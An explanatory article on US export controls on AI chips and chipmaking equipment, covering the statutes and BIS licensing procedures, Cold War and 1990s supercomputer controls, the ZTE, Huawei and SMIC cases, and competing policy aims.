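# United States export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

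## How United States export controls work

An export control is a legal duty to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has required this permission for the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models, and for the machines and software used to make those processors. China is the main target, but the rules also affect many other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides license applications and investigates violations. It does the same for encryption software, satellite parts and many other items, and many of its procedures date from the 1990s.

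Many companies help produce an AI chip, or accelerator. A designer such as Nvidia or AMD lays out the circuits, using design software from firms such as Cadence. Neither designer owns a chip factory, so a foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, makes the chips with machines from toolmakers such as Applied Materials in California and ASML in the Netherlands. Memory makers, most of them South Korean, supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, and packaging companies join the two. Server builders then mount the chips in machines that data center operators run, often for customers in other countries who rent computing time over the internet. A government can put a control at any of these points. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note on the newest rule, has advice for designers, foundries,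 packagers, cloud companies and data centers.

### The statute and the exemption from public comment

BIS's power comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under section 1753, the President "shall control" exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, whether by American or foreign parties. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is the handover of an item to a new user within the same foreign country. A license requirement can therefore still apply to a chip long after it has left the United States.

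Section 1752 lists purposes for export controls that are in tension, so supporters and opponents of tighter chip controls can both quote it accurately. Controls should preserve American military superiority. But the government should impose them only after fully considering their effect on the economy, and they should not damage American leadership in technology, which depends on American companies competing in world markets. Congress added that controls imposed by one country on widely available goods are generally less effective than controls shared with allies.

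Section 1754, as it appears in the U.S. Code, lists sixteen tools for controlling exports. They include a list of controlled goods, a list of foreign persons and uses that threaten national security, conditional licenses, exceptions to the license requirement, and a process for judging whether foreign substitutes make a control pointless. The sixteenth allows any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit.

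Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and then wait before the final version takes effect, and opponents can ask a court to review it under the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts export controls from nearly all of these requirements, including court review under the act. The remaining requirement is to notify one Senate committee and one House committee in advance, with an explanation. An older export statute had the same exemption, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows that Congress also said in that statute that it wanted public comment before controls took effect, where practicable, a statement that section 1762 lacks.

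Chip rules can arrive suddenly because BIS can issue them as interim final rules, which bind from the start while the agency collects comments and may revise them afterwards. BIS put its rule on remote access to AI chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on public display on November 16, 2026. The rule took effect three days later, with comments open until January 19, 2027. (Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence".) BIS can also skip comment entirely. On November 9, 2026, it extended its suspension of a rule about affiliates of restricted companies, the same day the old suspension ran out. BIS acknowledged in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that it had not considered the comments it already held.

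A ban that takes effect quickly gives buyers less time to stockpile than one announced months ahead. The speed also means that companies often discover a rule's mistakes when they already have to comply with it.

### The regulations and the control list

BIS's rules form the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They include the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. In other entries, B stands for the machines that produce or test such items, D for software and E for technology, meaning know-how. Computers containing the chips have their own entry, 4A090. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and usually need no license.

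Exporters classify their own goods but can ask BIS if they are unsure. BIS then has 14 days to answer under its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR on licensing.

### One shipment, question by question

Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants to buy Nvidia's H200, a data center chip, for a site in China. The exporter first determines whether the chips are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover anything physically in the United States and American-made items anywhere in the world. Foreign-made goods can also be covered because they were made with American technology or contain American parts. H200s shipped from a warehouse in the United States are subject to the EAR.

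The exporter next checks the H200's ECCN, which is 3A090, and its destination. An H200 needs a license to go to China, which is in Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo), or to Macau, which the chip rules treat the same way. Since November 19, 2026, it also needs one to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion, unless the customer is an American-headquartered company and the exporter files reports. If a German company were buying for a data center in Germany, the destination would not trigger a license requirement.

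The exporter then has to check the recipient. BIS's Entity List names foreign organizations that need a license even for goods that others may buy freely. For AI chips, a company also needs a license, wherever it takes delivery, if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. This includes a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Europe. The requirement dates from 2023, and BIS confirmed it in guidance of May 31, 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* summarizes.

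Some controls also depend on what the exporter knows about how the buyer plans to use the item. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so not asking is a poor defense. The German sale would need a license after all if the seller knew that the data center would supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

If any of these answers creates a license requirement, the exporter checks for a license exception, which allows a defined class of transactions without an individual license. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed several exceptions and kept one for the manufacture of advanced chips. No exception covers the sale of H200s to a Chinese data center, so the exporter must apply for a license.

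The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the license review policy, the standard that officials apply to that class of application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant makes an unusually good case. Under case-by-case review, officials start with no presumption either way. Some rules have a presumption of approval, and a few leave no discretion. For example, under section 1754 the Secretary of Commerce must refuse to license Americans' help with a nuclear explosive if that help would be material.

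Until January 2026, the H200 sale faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it eligible for case-by-case review if it meets certain conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. The buyer must screen the chips' remote users. An independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States before export.

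The relaxation was narrow. A presumption of denial still applied to selling the same chip to the same Chinese company from a warehouse in another country, or from the United States to that company's data center outside China. BIS expected the change to lead to about 100 more applications a year because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. Counts of denied licenses therefore understate the effect of a presumption of denial, because many exporters never apply.

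### Letters to one company, approvals for one site

BIS can also impose a license requirement without publishing a rule. Section 1754 allows it to tell a person "individually by specific notice" that an export now needs a license. This notice, called an is-informed letter, binds only the company that receives it, and competitors and the public may not learn of it until that company discloses it.

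BIS can grant a foreign site, such as a chip factory, validated end-user status, which lets it receive specified items without a separate license for each shipment. A committee of several agencies has 30 days to decide on a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information. An agency that disagrees with the decision can appeal through the same process as for an ordinary license, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation.

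### How four departments decide an application

Commerce receives license applications, but the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any of them. Defense concentrates on items controlled for national security or regional stability, including AI chips, whose rules are in the regional stability section of the regulations. Energy focuses mainly on nuclear proliferation.

BIS has nine days to approve the application, give notice that it intends to deny it, return it or refer it to the other departments. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite a basis in statute and regulation, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the application moves to progressively higher levels of review.

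| Stage | How it decides | Days to decide | Days to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | First review and referral | 9 | |
| Defense, State, Energy | Each makes a recommendation | 30 | |
| Operating Committee | The chair decides | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | 11 | 5 |

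The next appeal goes to the President. The days allowed for these steps total 90, the maximum for settling an application or sending it to the White House. Each appeal also needs a more senior signature. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign an appeal to the second committee, and the head of the department must sign an appeal to the board.

The chair of the Operating Committee is a Commerce appointee who hears the other departments and then decides alone, which gives Commerce a stronger position than a vote would. ECRA allows the committee to decide by majority vote on a few subjects, including jet engine technology and "emerging or foundational technology".

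A review can take more than 90 days because the clock stops while BIS waits for an applicant to answer questions or negotiate conditions, while officials check a foreign buyer in person, and while a foreign government considers giving assurances about the goods. BIS's own description, *Operating Committee (OC)*, gives the committee's 14 days as an average. An applicant facing refusal gets written reasons, as far as national security permits, and 20 days to respond. The refusal normally becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

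This procedure does not govern how rules are written. In its press release for the November 2026 remote access rule, BIS (2026) stated that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the National Security Council (the President's security staff) and the Treasury Department, which is not one of the four licensing departments.

### Penalties, money and staff

BIS can fine violators and bar them from exporting, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges. A license obtained with a false statement is void from the day it was issued. The fines have grown quickly. The head of BIS told a House committee that they totaled $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and that by mid-July 2026 the agency had already imposed twice the 2025 amount in administrative penalties (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). A few cases account for much of this. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million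 over illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment, and Cadence received a $95 million penalty over exports of chip design software. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how often BIS catches violators.

Kessler was asking Congress for money at the time, and said his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS is small for its task. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. Much of the recent growth went to controls on Russia and to a new office for the security of communications supply chains.

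The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has an enacted budget of $235 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The administration requested $450 million for 2027 and, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports, 1,077 positions. Most of the increase would go to the enforcement unit. Kessler said the unit would grow from 299 positions in 2026 to 669 under the request, and the number of officials stationed abroad would rise from 25 to 65. The current 25 cover all controlled products, not only AI chips, in every country.

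### The main chip rules, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: BIS cuts off China's access to high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100, the starting point in Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
- October 2023: BIS widens the controls on chips and tools, with the chip rule effective November 17, per Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
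- September 2024: BIS adds worldwide controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking items, per Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*.
- December 5, 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) appears, alongside Entity List changes and removals of validated end users.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with most compliance due from May 15, per Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.
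- January 16, 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out customer checks for foundries and packagers.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as Greenberg Traurig recount.
- September 30, 2025: BIS extends end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, in the rule that BIS later kept on hold.
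- November 10, 2025: BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) takes effect.
- January 15, 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China and Macau.
- April 9, 2026: BIS (2026) postpones an April 13 cutoff in the foundry rule.
- May 31, 2026: BIS confirms that the license requirement covers Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, in the guidance Greenberg Traurig describe.
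- November 9, 2026: BIS extends the affiliates suspension to January 10, 2027.
- November 19, 2026: BIS restricts chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely, adds five countries to the license requirement and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

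## Earlier controls on supercomputers, ZTE and Huawei

The United States had controlled computer exports for decades before it restricted AI chips. During the Cold War it coordinated these controls with allies through a committee called CoCom, and in the 1990s it tried to restrict supercomputer exports by setting a speed threshold. From 2018 to 2020 it targeted individual Chinese companies: the telecommunications equipment makers ZTE and Huawei, and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry.

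### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began in 1949 with the United States and seven western European countries. By the late 1980s it had seventeen members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It was not based on a treaty. According to *COCOM* (Lewis, 1990), staff in Paris kept three lists, covering atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). Members had to agree unanimously to add or remove an item. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

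The unanimity rule let the United States keep items on the list after other members had stopped supporting controls on them, and those members then enforced the controls laxly. Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada argued for years that a shorter list would be more credible and easier to enforce.

The best-known breach of CoCom's controls involved companies in two member countries. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-guided milling machines for making submarine propellers, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms maker, supplied the control units. Toshiba Machine had described the machines to Japanese officials as a simpler model that CoCom did not restrict. The sale became public in 1987, and the next year Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine, and federal purchases from its parent company, for three years. CoCom's list already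 covered the machines, but CoCom had no inspectors of its own and relied on each government to check what its exporters declared.

Analysts disagree about whether CoCom worked. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* argues that it did, "for all intents and purposes", although only the United States controlled reexports. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) argues that the Soviet Union got key technologies anyway, and that expanding the controls weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) cites the "woeful" state of Soviet-bloc technology after the collapse as evidence of CoCom's effect, but central planning could explain much of that too. The evidence that controls worked is better for the largest computers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart,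 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, found few cases in which hostile countries covertly acquired and used Western ones. Only a handful of companies made such machines, and each sale was large enough to monitor.

CoCom closed on March 31, 1994. According to its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, members no longer considered an East-West focus the right basis for controls. The Arrangement, established in 1996, is much weaker. Members report certain sales and refusals to each other, but each decides its own licenses. No member can veto another's sale, and one may sell what another has just refused. China has never joined, but Russia has been a member from the start and can block additions to the common control list, because changes require consensus.

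### A speed limit for computers

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. For seven years officials worked from a list naming the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Sales of faster machines came with security safeguards, which could include 24-hour surveillance and audits of the buyer's computing records.

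MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated it from the hardware alone, because CoCom's members did not want a measure that depended on software, as the results of test programs do. The main inputs were how fast each processing element could work and how many bits it handled at a time. Today's limit on AI chips also starts from peak speed and bit length. But MTOPS gave only a rough idea of how well a machine would do a particular job, especially one that needed fast communication between computers.

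The limit soon applied to ordinary products. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's machines now exceeded it. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan objected, and the two governments settled on 1,500.

### When a threshold can work

Goodman and colleagues then argued that a control on computers makes sense only if an important military or intelligence task needs a fast computer, a hostile country has the skill to carry out that task, and governments can control the machines in practice.

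The test gives a range for the threshold. Its lower bound is the higher of two speeds: *U*, the fastest computer that governments can no longer control, and *F*, the fastest that the target country can build or buy elsewhere. For the upper bound, the researchers asked people who did the work for the slowest machine on which they could still do it usefully. Let *m* be the lowest of these requirements that is still above the lower bound. A threshold *T* is viable if

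max(*U*, *F*) ≤ *T* < *m*

An export control threshold must be high enough that the government isn't trying to stop computers that will get through anyway, but low enough that it doesn't release computers a hostile country needs for an important task. If no important task needs more computing power than the computers that will get through anyway can provide, no viable threshold exists.

For mid-1995, the researchers put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They assumed that a computer could no longer be controlled about two years after its launch, once resellers had distributed it widely and owners had begun to replace it. The first cluster of important tasks, which included developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images, started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. This left a viable range for controls, but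 it was closing. The researchers expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, while better software would reduce the computing power each task required. They recommended repeating the exercise every year. They also concluded that basic nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the original reasons for the controls, no longer required a computer that could be controlled.

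Goodman and colleagues' estimate of *U* was the weak point of their study. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence in the study that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. For example, the study's estimates of how many units would be hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. That finding does not settle whether the machines could be controlled, because Goodman and colleagues were mostly worried about American machines leaking through resellers, which nobody had measured.

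### Tiers, rising limits and clusters

In January 1996 the Clinton administration drew on the study to sort countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licenses, while tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing. Tier 2, which covered countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and eastern Europe, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. The limits for the about 50 countries in tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel, were 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Officials could not explain to GAO why they chose 2,000, which was well below the level described in the study as controllable.

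Exporters now had to work out for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was civilian. The number of computer licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million after 17 computers were illegally exported to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute and had to be returned.

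A November 1997 law required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Officials also had to visit each computer after delivery. These visits confirmed where a computer was but not how its owner used it, and about 700 were overdue by January 2002.

Presidents kept raising the limits. In the table, the figures before 1996 come from the general definition of a supercomputer, and the later ones are the limits for tier 3 countries.

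| Announced or in force | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992. Even so, the increases sometimes came late. If the Stanford projections were right, the 7,000 MTOPS limit stopped being viable in 1997, two years before the administration moved to raise it.

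Frequent updates to the controls could not stop people from linking smaller computers to match the power of a restricted one. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available computers, when a single machine above 28,000 MTOPS needed a license. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people worldwide, including in China and India, had the skills to build clusters, though running one was harder than building it.

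In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies each processor's rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor (one with built-in instructions for working on a row of numbers at once) and by 0.3 if not, then adds up the results. The government meant the measure to separate specialized supercomputers from machines built from common parts. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. Officials could not document how they had chosen it, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would have needed no license under the new limit.

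### ZTE

In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and agreed to civil and criminal penalties of $1.19 billion. The settlement included a ban on exports to the company, which BIS suspended on condition that ZTE complied with the agreement. ZTE then told BIS that it had disciplined the employees involved, but it had paid many of them full bonuses. On April 15, 2018, BIS activated the ban with its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

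The denial order against ZTE covered common, off-the-shelf parts as well as advanced technology, and threatened to put the company out of business, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), an alert from the law firm Wiley. American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm chips and Corning glass, according to a JD Supra article from the time. Unable to ship phones without these parts, ZTE announced within weeks that it had stopped its main operations.

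On May 13 President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. Commerce announced a new settlement on June 7. ZTE had to replace its management and accept a team of compliance specialists for ten years. It paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, on top of $892 million it had already paid, and BIS lifted the ban on July 13, according to Thompson Hine (2018). Members of both parties in Congress backed legislation to restore the ban, but it failed.

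The terms for ZTE were severe. But BIS had imposed the ban because ZTE lied to investigators, and it became something the President could trade away during wider trade talks, at the request of another head of state. The episode also gave other Chinese companies reason to depend less on American parts.

### Huawei, ASML and SMIC

BIS added Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates to the Entity List on May 16, 2019. The rule required a license to supply them with anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Within days, BIS (2019) issued a temporary general license that allowed some dealings to continue. In June, after meeting Xi in Osaka, Trump said that American companies could keep selling to Huawei, so the listing too became part of the trade talks. In August, BIS listed 46 more affiliates.

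Huawei was harder to restrict than ZTE because it designed many of its own chips, and TSMC could still make them in Taiwan. Chips made abroad were often not subject to the EAR, so BIS extended the regulations in May 2020 to certain foreign-made items going to Huawei.

The American campaign over chipmaking machines began more quietly. In April 2018, SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine from ASML, the only company that makes these machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale* reports that the Dutch government granted an export license. Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020), in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch, and that White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with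 their prime minister. The license expired unused in mid-2019, and the Dutch did not renew it. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) credits American rules from 2019 with blocking these sales, but Alper and colleagues describe a decision the Dutch made after American lobbying.

On December 18, 2020, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, on much milder terms than Huawei's. The presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below, including EUV equipment, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70 entities to Entity List including many in China*. BIS reviewed applications for everything else case by case. A Commerce official called this a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). SMIC mostly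 made older chips, and the official said it would certainly need an American tool to reach 10 nanometers. But many chipmaking machines can work on both older and newer chips, so they could fall outside the "uniquely required" category.

### How far AI chips resemble these cases

By the Stanford test, AI chips in 2022 look like a better target for controls than supercomputers did in 1996. TSMC made nearly all of the best chips, and ASML was the only maker of EUV machines. That is closer to the 1980s, when two countries made most supercomputers, than to later years, when dozens of companies sold fast processors. Clusters are also less of a loophole, because the AI rules apply to the processor itself, while the 1990s limits applied to whole computers and left ordinary processors uncontrolled. But a buyer can still build a cluster from chips just under the limit.

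The lower bound now depends much more on China. In 1998 GAO believed that China's domestically built computers had limited capabilities. Huawei now designs AI chips and SMIC can manufacture them, so the lower bound will rise as their chips improve, whatever happens to smuggling. Blocking EUV machines is partly an attempt to slow that rise.

The upper bound is the hardest part to apply to AI. Designing an aircraft takes a certain amount of computing, and anything beyond that adds little. AI developers can almost always use more, and they can often make up for slower chips by buying more of them or waiting longer. A chip threshold therefore mostly makes AI development slower and more expensive, and rarely makes a task impossible. Goodman and colleagues saw value in this too, because they thought the United States benefits when its adversaries face more cost, delay and uncertainty in getting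 technology than Americans do.

China is also a much bigger customer than the Soviet Union ever was. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* points out that the Cold War controls fell on countries that were already economically isolated. China is deeply tied into world trade, so each restriction costs American and allied companies more in lost sales and gives Beijing more ways to retaliate. No successor to CoCom can veto a sale, so Washington has to win over the governments of chipmaking countries one at a time, as it did with the Dutch, or claim jurisdiction over their companies' products.

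## What the chip controls are for, and who argues for what

The test Goodman and colleagues proposed in 1995 starts from a task the government wants to keep a hostile country from doing. American officials have never agreed on what that task is for AI chips. Some want to keep the chips away from China's military, and some want to hold back Chinese AI as a whole. Others want Chinese companies to keep buying American chips, but not the best ones.

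In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The H200 was then one generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's best line. Whether allowing these sales was a mistake depends mostly on what the controls are for.

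### Keeping the chips from China's military

When BIS introduced the controls in October 2022, it said that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons and to speed up military decisions. Hardly anyone in Washington disputes the aim of preventing this. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met one American in either party who would let China's military use "America's own AI technology against us" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

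Many military uses need far less computing than a leading AI model, so a few thousand smuggled chips could be enough for them. A ban on sales to the whole country is an inefficient way to keep out so few chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2025 that China's military would avoid American chips anyway, because Washington could cut off the supply.

Supporters of a broad ban reply that US officials cannot track a chip once it is in China, where the government presses private companies to share technology with the armed forces. A commercial lab can also hand over a finished model without moving any chips. This is a good answer, but it changes the purpose of the controls. If any strong Chinese model is a potential military asset, the aim becomes holding back Chinese AI in general rather than denying chips to the military.

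The H200's age hardly matters to people who care only about military use, because an older chip can do most military work. They care more about who the buyer is and whether anyone can verify that.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. His reason was that computing is a "force multiplier" that speeds up work in almost every other field, including weapons. He also cited the controls on Russia as proof that restrictions can "degrade" an adversary's battlefield capabilities over time.

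A fixed limit on the chips China may buy soon produces a much larger gap than a limit that rises with each new generation. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last. If China may always buy chips two generations old, the best American chip stays four times as fast as the best one China may buy. If the limit instead stays fixed at today's two-generation-old chips, that ratio doubles with each new generation and reaches 32 after three.

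Sullivan's formula sets no limit on the controls, so it always supports adding another item to the list. Officials can't use it to decide whether another few months of lead are worth a quarrel with the Dutch government or the loss of a large market. Lind and Mastanduno's criticism of how CoCom's controls expanded applies here too.

The best reply is that the old policy of keeping a fixed gap was safe only if the United States stayed ahead, and that was a guess. Sullivan described a competitor ready to spend almost without limit to overtake it. After leaving office, he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington had for decades assumed its lead was durable, perhaps even self-sustaining. In the same essay he called for "a clear definition of success", which the goal of a lead "as large as possible" does not provide.

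Under Sullivan's policy, the United States would have refused to sell China the H200. The older policy, which aimed to keep China a couple of generations behind, would also have ruled out the sale in December 2025, because the H200 was only one generation behind Blackwell. It would have allowed the sale once Nvidia had replaced Blackwell.

### Slowing China's most capable AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a more specific reason in a January 2025 essay. He expected AI systems to outperform almost all people at almost everything within a few years, and thought that building them would take millions of chips. He argued that if China could not get that many, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only countries with such systems. Because the systems could help build better ones, a short lead could, in his view, become a lasting one. Senator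 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, made a similar argument at the December hearing, predicting "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence".

Amodei was writing days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled investors with a strong model trained at modest cost. Many people took this as evidence that clever engineering can make up for missing chips. Amodei replied that developers spend such savings on training better models, so efficiency makes each chip more valuable and a shortage more damaging. His argument holds as long as more computing keeps producing better systems. It is a weaker answer to another worry, that openly trying to keep powerful AI from China will push both countries to hurry and make safety agreements harder to reach.

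On this view, the total amount of computing matters more than the speed of any one chip. A few thousand H200s would change little, but a million could train leading models. The January 2026 rule caps Chinese purchases of that chip at half the American total, so Chinese buyers could get a third of the two markets' combined supply, and the limit rises whenever American customers buy more. Rented chips add as much computing as purchased ones, so people with this aim also want controls on remote access. They want controls too on the machines that would let China make its own chips in volume.

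### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips, though not its best ones, to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his testimony for the December 2026 hearing, that the country is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

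Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting code. Developers who can buy Nvidia chips have little reason to switch. If export controls prevent that, they have to improve the software for Huawei's chips, which benefits everyone who later considers buying them, including customers outside China.

But Chinese labs can use the chips as soon as they arrive, while the benefit to the United States comes later, if at all. Dependence gives Washington leverage only over future supplies, because it cannot take back chips already sold. Beijing also remembers what happened to ZTE, and it can order companies to buy Chinese chips whatever their programmers prefer. Warren went further at the hearing and accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China. In his statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia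 had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China.

Lutnick's answer to the worry about computing power was to hold back the best products. Huang's answer was that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Huang's principle is hard to combine with large sales to China while supply is short. ABC News reports that manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory have all lagged behind demand. During such a shortage, a chip made for a Chinese customer can use parts that an American customer needs.

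Someone persuaded by Lutnick and Huang would sell the H200 to China. They would set the export limit by comparing chips with Huawei's best rather than Nvidia's. In their view, nobody would want a chip much weaker than Huawei's, so the limit has to rise as Huawei improves.

### Protecting revenue and avoiding substitution

In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure, said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and argued that the restrictions had given Chinese rivals energy and government support. By this reasoning, lost sales shrink the budget for designing the next American chip and enlarge a competitor's budget. ECRA's list of purposes contains some of the same reasoning. Tiahrt (2026) drew on the same concern in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, which urged lawmakers to pass the annual defense bill without harming the AI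 chip industry.

However, China had been subsidizing its chip industry for years before 2022 and would probably have continued without the controls. Nvidia can also sell most of the chips it doesn't sell in China to buyers elsewhere, at least while customers are waiting for chips. The argument about revenue is therefore stronger for toolmakers such as Applied Materials, which sell to a limited number of chip factories, many of them Chinese.

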